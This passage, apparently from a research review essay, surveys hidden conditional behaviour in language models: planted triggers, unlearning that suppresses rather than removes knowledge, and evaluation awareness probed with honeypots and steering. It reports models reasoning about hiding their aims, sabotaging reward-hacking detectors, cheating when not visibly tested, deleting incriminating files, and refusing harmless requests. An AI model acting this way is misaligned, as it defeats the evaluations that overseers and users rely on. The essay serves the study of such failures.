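| Both, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

One model talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning reuses neurons that already had clear roles, so changes in them can be interpreted.

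These three rates cover only models that had a hidden behaviour, so they do not measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers using descriptions of the training, which a developer investigating a real unknown behaviour would not have.

### Unlearned knowledge and hidden knowledge

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had been through various kinds of unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge and leave the rest intact. The target was hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity. The standard check is a multiple-choice exam of 1,987 questions with four options each. A model that scores about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, appears to have forgotten the material.

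The researchers also scored the same questions by ignoring the letters A to D and comparing the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the answers. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A high ranking on one question does not prove that the model retains the fact, because some wrong answers may have been less plausible as text. But a model that had lost the knowledge should not do so well across most of the questions.

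Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it, mainly in two ways. In some models, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers, and later layers suppress it just before the output. In others, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's internal computations. The methods that did best on the standard exam seem to work in this second way.

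*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from activations in Qwen and Gemma models, where three unlearning methods seemed to suppress knowledge more than remove it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* gives a simpler example. Ablating one feature for French, found with a sparse autoencoder, stopped Gemma 3 from writing French but left its understanding of French and its general reasoning intact. A test of French writing alone would have suggested that the model had lost the language.

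Ordinary tests of a backdoored model miss the conditional behaviour because they lack the trigger. Trigger-like unlearning creates the opposite problem. Every question in a cybersecurity exam contains the trigger, so the exam tests the model only while the suppression is active. A low score therefore cannot show whether the knowledge is also unavailable in other contexts. The nine models that did not rank the right answer first on most questions may have lost more of the knowledge, or they may still have it in a form that this second scoring method does not detect.

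## Evidence from models built for public use

Developers train models for public use on many datasets and in many reinforcement learning environments, and nobody can check every pattern in them. A behaviour can therefore become tied to a condition even when nobody planted a trigger or deliberately trained the model on bad examples.

### Misalignment that remained in agentic tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, as when a coding model makes its program exit with a success code before any test has run. The researchers taught a pretrained model about such tricks, mainly through synthetic documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where these tricks worked.

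Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. When it worked on the researchers' code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools and acted over many steps. The training had little effect there because the safety data did not cover agentic tasks, although nobody had chosen them as a trigger. More varied safety data helped, much as clean examples that contain a trigger weaken that trigger in the regression model.

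Inoculation prompting, in which the instructions during reinforcement learning presented reward hacking as acceptable, also reduced other misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated on code more than 99% of the time. Laboratory models often misbehave again when given their training prompt, so developers should also test the inoculated model with the instruction permitting reward hacking restored.

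This experiment is the closest to real training, but its rates do not apply to released models. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and picked environments where the tricks would work.

### Triggers in format and style

Released models also have odd conditional behaviours. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 13. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the model on a similar sum in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The table shows five of the wordings.

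| Question | Model answered no |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |

The researchers could not find a rule that explains which wordings fail. Their general explanation is that developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, which also differ in ways nobody intended. If most of the formally worded requests come from a coding dataset, a model may learn to respond to formal wording with code.

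To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built an automated search called SURF. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as "the query is in Russian", and a judge scores the responses for a chosen fault. The search uses features from the worst cases more often in the next round. In searches for refusals of harmless requests, all 75 of the final prompts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a small version of Grok 4.1. Only 13% succeeded against Gemini 3 and 1% against Claude Opus 4.5.

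These figures measure how easily a search finds failures, which users would encounter far less often. But when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled each version 100 times, the average failure rate was still generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made failures in Claude models much rarer, so people who use those models without a system prompt probably see more failures.

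The developers of these models do not publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. One of Tülu's mathematics datasets contains LaTeX, a typesetting code, in 23% of prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. That dataset also uses a Python library that Tülu cannot run in 65% of its answers. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu used the library 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it invented the library's output. The behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

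Tülu's training data includes about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test whether the corrections caused these false denials, the researchers trained new models with fewer corrections, or with added examples that accepted true claims. Both changes reduced the false denials, and every model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. A developer who knows what triggers an unwanted behaviour can therefore reduce it while keeping a closely related behaviour that is wanted.

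Later training is a less dependable way to remove these habits. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu's habits and weakened others, in ways the researchers could not predict, but generally did not remove them. Tülu models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all had the habits.

### Being tested as a trigger

A sign that someone is testing the model could be a much more serious trigger than LaTeX. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good behaviour is conditional, and testers will not see how it behaves without the trigger. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

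The simplest way to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested is to count how often they say so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models did this extremely rarely in its tests, but treats the count as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the answers of six open models with their activations. They computed a direction in the activations from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the task as real use or as a test. At the best layer, this direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark questions gave no hint of awareness. In most of the models,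 the direction was no better than a random one at predicting which answers did contain a hint.

An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, and benchmark questions differ from conversations in topic, style and length, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. Still, steering towards the test side raised the average score for voiced awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, in three of the four models steered. The fourth, Qwen3-32B, responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing.

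Heidari and colleagues also examined Olmo 3 at successive stages of training. The base model already separated tests from real use to some extent, and supervised fine-tuning made the separation clearer. Ordinary training is evidently enough to give a model the information it would need to behave differently in tests.

### Steering a model to act as if it is deployed

To find out whether a model uses that information, researchers can suppress it during a test:

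1. Compute a steering vector for test awareness from a prompt that describes a test and one that describes a real conversation.
2. Run a safety test while steering against this vector.
3. Compare the model's conduct with its unsteered conduct, and with its conduct when steered along random vectors of equal strength.

If conduct gets worse only with the test vector, the model's good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

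In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues checked the method on a behaviour they had trained into a model themselves. They trained a 49-billion-parameter model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it detected signs of a test, and to treat a certain cue as proof of one. Steering made the model write code as it would in deployment even when the cue was present. They had computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so the method does not require examples of the conditional behaviour. A behaviour that arose without deliberate training might respond differently.

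Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* applies the method to a production model. The researchers used 14 vectors: four came from pairs of prompts, and ten were sparse autoencoder features for ideas such as fiction, simulation and suspicious content. The main test had 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave with little apparent risk of getting caught. In one, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when nothing would be logged.

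| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering along ten random autoencoder features produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots and reduced talk of testing by less. So some of the model's good conduct in the honeypots seems to depend on seeing the scenario as a test, but most of it persisted under steering. Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4.

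The random vectors are a useful control, but an incomplete one because they matched the strength of the other autoencoder features and not that of the vectors made from pairs of prompts. The researchers also chose steering strengths by trial to get large effects without obvious damage, and 8–9% is the highest of 14 results. In the research sabotage test, the rise was one or a few cases out of 50.

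Steering could also make a model behave worse without making it believe the situation is real. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such an act. Anthropic suggests steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may have slightly impaired its reasoning. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" might also make a model less wary. That would fit the longer automated audits, where most of the increase in bad behaviour came from the model going along with harmful instructions.

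Even if a model's behaviour does depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, the model isn't necessarily scheming. As Anthropic points out, recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles. The cause matters less to a user, because either way the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and suppressing test awareness made the model behave slightly worse. Deception rose more in Claude Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models.

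### Translating activations into text

Steering requires a researcher to choose a direction in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does not require this choice and is made of two language models. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in activations.

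Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian answer. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This mistake in the data had trained the model to detect faint signs of a user's native language and answer in it.

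They also looked for unspoken test awareness. For each transcript, they translated the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response into descriptions, and counted the transcript as aware if any description indicated a test. They counted 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

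The measure is sensitive to error because it counts a transcript if the grader flags any one of 50 descriptions. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 description in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The real coding transcripts suggest that such errors are rare in ordinary use, but they may be more common on exam questions, because a grader can easily mistake a description of an exam format for awareness of a test. Experiments that changed the conditions provide better evidence. Steering towards test awareness raised the measured rate and steering against it lowered the rate in all six evaluations where the researchers tried both. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they rewrote, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

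These results concern what the model represents, and do not show that it would behave worse if it thought the situation was real. A toy experiment on Opus 4.6 comes closer to linking an unspoken belief to an action. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description of the activation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference as a steering vector. This vector made the model choose odd numbers more often than a random vector did. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear through the public API.

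The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers trust themes that recur across several tokens more than single statements. They also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, possibly including the trigger of a planted backdoor. This is the most important limitation for a developer worried about hidden triggers, and nobody yet knows how often it applies.

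### The newest models

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November. The card reports that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. An AI investigator with tools for reading activations produced the evidence, and a judge model scored it.

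cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how awareness changed those choices, or by how much. The objection is fair. A model that politely points out an unrealistic detail and a model that decides not to steal could both count towards the 43%, and only the second would give a reason to doubt the safety results.

An outside test of Claude Fable 5.2 measured one such effect. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a honeypot task in which it sometimes cheated. Adding one line to the start of the prompt, describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference in Fable 5.1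 (57% and 53%).

This is a conditional behaviour with a natural trigger, and the effect is much larger than in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments. It appeared without steering, so damage from steering cannot explain it. But the result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Few real tests are labelled so plainly as tests, and a model might reasonably take the line as a hint that cheating would defeat the purpose of the task.

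The same model hardly cheated in most of peralice's other honeypots. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. A low cheating rate in honeypots may therefore partly reflect how easy they are to recognise.

### Who can check, and what remains uncounted

Outsiders can run tests like peralice's on any released model, but steering and reading activations require the weights. For Claude models, Anthropic therefore chose which vectors and scenarios to use and which results to publish. It did publish unflattering results, including the rise in misconduct under steering. Outside review has difficulties too, and Heidari and colleagues cite an independent evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned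 being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

None of these studies can be used to estimate how many conditional behaviours a production model has. SURF used features taken from Tülu's training data and searched only single exchanges, so it could not find a condition that develops over a long conversation. The awareness studies tested for one trigger that researchers already suspected.

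Comparing independent searches could give a rough count of triggers. Suppose one search finds 40 triggers and another finds 30, 20 of which the first also found. The first search found two-thirds of what the second found, so if every trigger were equally easy to find, there would be about 60. But some triggers are much harder to find than others. Both searches would probably miss a behaviour that depends on an exact date or phrase, and the estimate of 60 would not include it.
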